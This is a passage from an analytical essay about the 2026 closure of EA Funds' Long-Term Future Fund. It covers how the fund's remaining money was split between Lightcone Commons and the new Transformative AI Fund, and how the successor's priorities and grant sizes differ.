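By August 2026 Parikh thought other funders had taken on much of this work. He wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* that they now ran high-volume programmes in technical AI safety, career transitions, policy and field-building. Many were trying to work out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. He did not name the programmes, so it is hard to tell whether any would have considered a stranger's request for $8,000.

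The fund still had about $3.7 million, nearly four times its reserve in July 2023, when the managers raised the funding bar to 2.9 and put grants on hold.

Parikh stressed that he was speaking for himself when he gave his other reasons. He cared more about noticing important ideas that others had overlooked, and acting on them quickly, than about a shortage of hours for evaluating applications, which he did not think was the field's main problem. He doubted that full-time grantmakers were well placed to find and act on such ideas, because they spend so little time doing research or building organisations. But he also thought that CEA, which now housed EA Funds, needed dedicated staff to get through large numbers of small grants. The LTFF's part-time managers had been poorly suited to that work, and some applicants had waited five months for an answer.

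The managers also had other work they expected to do more good. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders consider the same applications.

Parikh argued against giving the fund's name to a new team, because the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and their successors should build their own reputation. This seems right, especially since so many results had depended on which manager read an application.

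### The grants Parikh would not consider

Parikh's last reason matters most to anyone inferring what the fund wanted from the grants it made. He wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about had also created the most legal risk for CEA. These included grants to individuals and for-profit companies, grants for work close to policy or non-partisan advocacy, and grants for projects that could have damaged the reputation of CEA or effective altruism. They took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities".

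He thought this was a reasonable trade-off for CEA, though not one he wanted to keep making. But it means that the list of grants reflects both what the managers thought would do good and what their host organisation could comfortably pay for.

Suppose the fund receives 40 applications for research stipends and 40 for advocacy, all equally good, and approves a quarter of those it considers. If a manager sets aside half of the advocacy applications because of the legal work involved, the database will show ten stipends and five advocacy grants. A reader would conclude that the fund liked research twice as much as advocacy, even though it liked both equally. Scores would not explain the difference either, because the manager sets those applications aside before anyone scores them.

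Legal caution may have been another reason, besides those the fund gave in 2024, that only a small share of the published grants went to AI governance. But Parikh did not say when it began to affect him. He was also describing his own behaviour, though he understood that the other managers had similar preferences.

It is a much less likely explanation for the decline in upskilling grants. Parikh also listed individuals as a complication, but the fund kept paying dozens of individual researchers a year while it nearly stopped paying learners. The managers had also told donors explicitly that they were less interested in beginners, so the decline matches their stated preference.

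The late 2024 argument was that the LTFF was more willing than most funders to risk bad publicity. Parikh's account is consistent with this, because a fund can take more of that risk than its peers and still turn away work it would like to support. But someone with an unusual project who relied on the claim could not have known that a refusal might be unrelated to the project's merits.

### The last $3.7 million

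The managers split the remaining money. They would keep control of about $2.8 million for existing applications and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million would help start a new fund at EA Funds. They wanted to avoid lowering their standards for grants just to spend all the money.

The managers would spend some of the larger part on grants from existing applications, which they would continue to assess in the usual way, and the rest through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Parikh did not say how they would split the money, though he calls Lightcone Commons the primary route in one passage of his post.

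Lightcone Commons works quite differently from an average of scores. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each one. If several funders want to pay for the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Say the LTFF brings $2 million and another funder brings $8 million, and both want to support a researcher who needs $50,000. The LTFF's share is

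$50,000 × 2 / (2 + 8) = $10,000.

Under the LTFF's own rules, an application with one score of +5 and two zeros would fail. In this system, one enthusiastic evaluator might be enough to get it funded, if a funder gave that person's ranking enough weight. The first round was expected to give away $15 million to $25 million, so the LTFF would supply at most 19% of it.

Habryka was both a manager of the LTFF and the founder of the platform, which waived its 5% fee on the fund's contribution, worth up to $140,000. A commenter welcomed this but thought the more important conflict was in choosing who got the grants, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it. Rebecca Kagan made a similar observation about the LTFF in 2023, and moving the money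 to a new platform with some of the same people does little to change these conflicts.

Applicants who had allowed the fund to share their applications did not need to reapply, because the managers had already sent those applications to Lightcone Commons. Parikh might also pass promising applications to the new fund, and he promised to tell people if he did.

The final balance may have grown slightly after the announcement. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* says the fund no longer takes donations, but Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that gifts to its own pooled fund before October 2026 would still be divided between the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which was also closing. Both funds planned a last round in late 2026. Giving What We Can had approached eight possible evaluators about replacing them in its recommendations,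 and only one was ready. Small donors had lost both of the funds that Giving What We Can had relied on in this area, even if there were plenty of large funders in 2026, as Parikh thought.

### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on 11 August 2026, the date on the forum's page about it (*Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund full-time, with Parikh as an adviser. EA Funds' official page, also titled *Transformative AI Fund*, sets out what it will fund.

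| | LTFF's call for early 2025 | Transformative AI Fund, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Welcome | Welcome |
| Learners | Career changers | Training for researchers and practitioners |
| Grant size | Not given | Usually $10,000 to $150,000, rarely above $300,000 |
| Biosecurity and nuclear risk | Possible, but AI has priority | Only where they overlap with AI |
| Applications | By a deadline, or wait for the next round | At any time |

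The fund will also consider work on "flourishing futures" and on whether AI systems could be sentient, but expects to make few such grants. It does not plan to make any grants above about $1 million for the foreseeable future.

The largest difference is in emphasis. EA Funds argues that the field has built fellowships, courses and research programmes to develop people, but has done much less to start the organisations that would employ them. In the launch announcement, Lundin listed upskilling grants among the things the field already had. Lundin also cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy, and argued that the field has too few organisations to use that much money.

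The new fund has in effect sided with Adam Gleave, who preferred to help organisations grow, in his 2020 argument with Linsefors. The case is reasonable, since a trained researcher with no employer is not much use to the field. Its weak point is the supply of founders, because EA Funds admits that good ones are hard to find. It hopes more people will try to start organisations if they can get early money without months of fundraising. But if organisations grow out of collaborations between independent researchers, as Linsefors argued, a fund that supported fewer of these researchers might eventually have fewer founders to choose from.

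Training is still in scope on the official page, which makes the page more encouraging than the argument behind it for somebody who wants to learn the field. The sums are less encouraging. In the year to April 2024, the LTFF's median grant for learning alone was $7,619, below the new fund's usual range. The range is not a strict minimum, but a person who needs $5,000 for a course is no longer a typical applicant. The $0.9 million in seed money would pay for only 21 grants at the LTFF's average of about $42,000, or six at $150,000.

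The new fund has not promised a response time. Lundin wanted to wait until the team could meet one, and warned that answers would be slow at first. EA Funds expects to publish the first quarterly report before the end of 2026. No report is known to have appeared by early October, eight weeks after the launch, so there are no published grants yet to compare with the priorities. Giving What We Can has arranged to evaluate the fund in early 2027.

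EA Funds plans to break down its grants by cause and size in these reports, and to explain a representative selection of them, which the LTFF's managers did not try to do in their 2024 report. It has not promised to publish acceptance rates for different kinds of applicant. Without these rates, people seeking money to learn the field still won't be able to tell whether few of them apply or few succeed.
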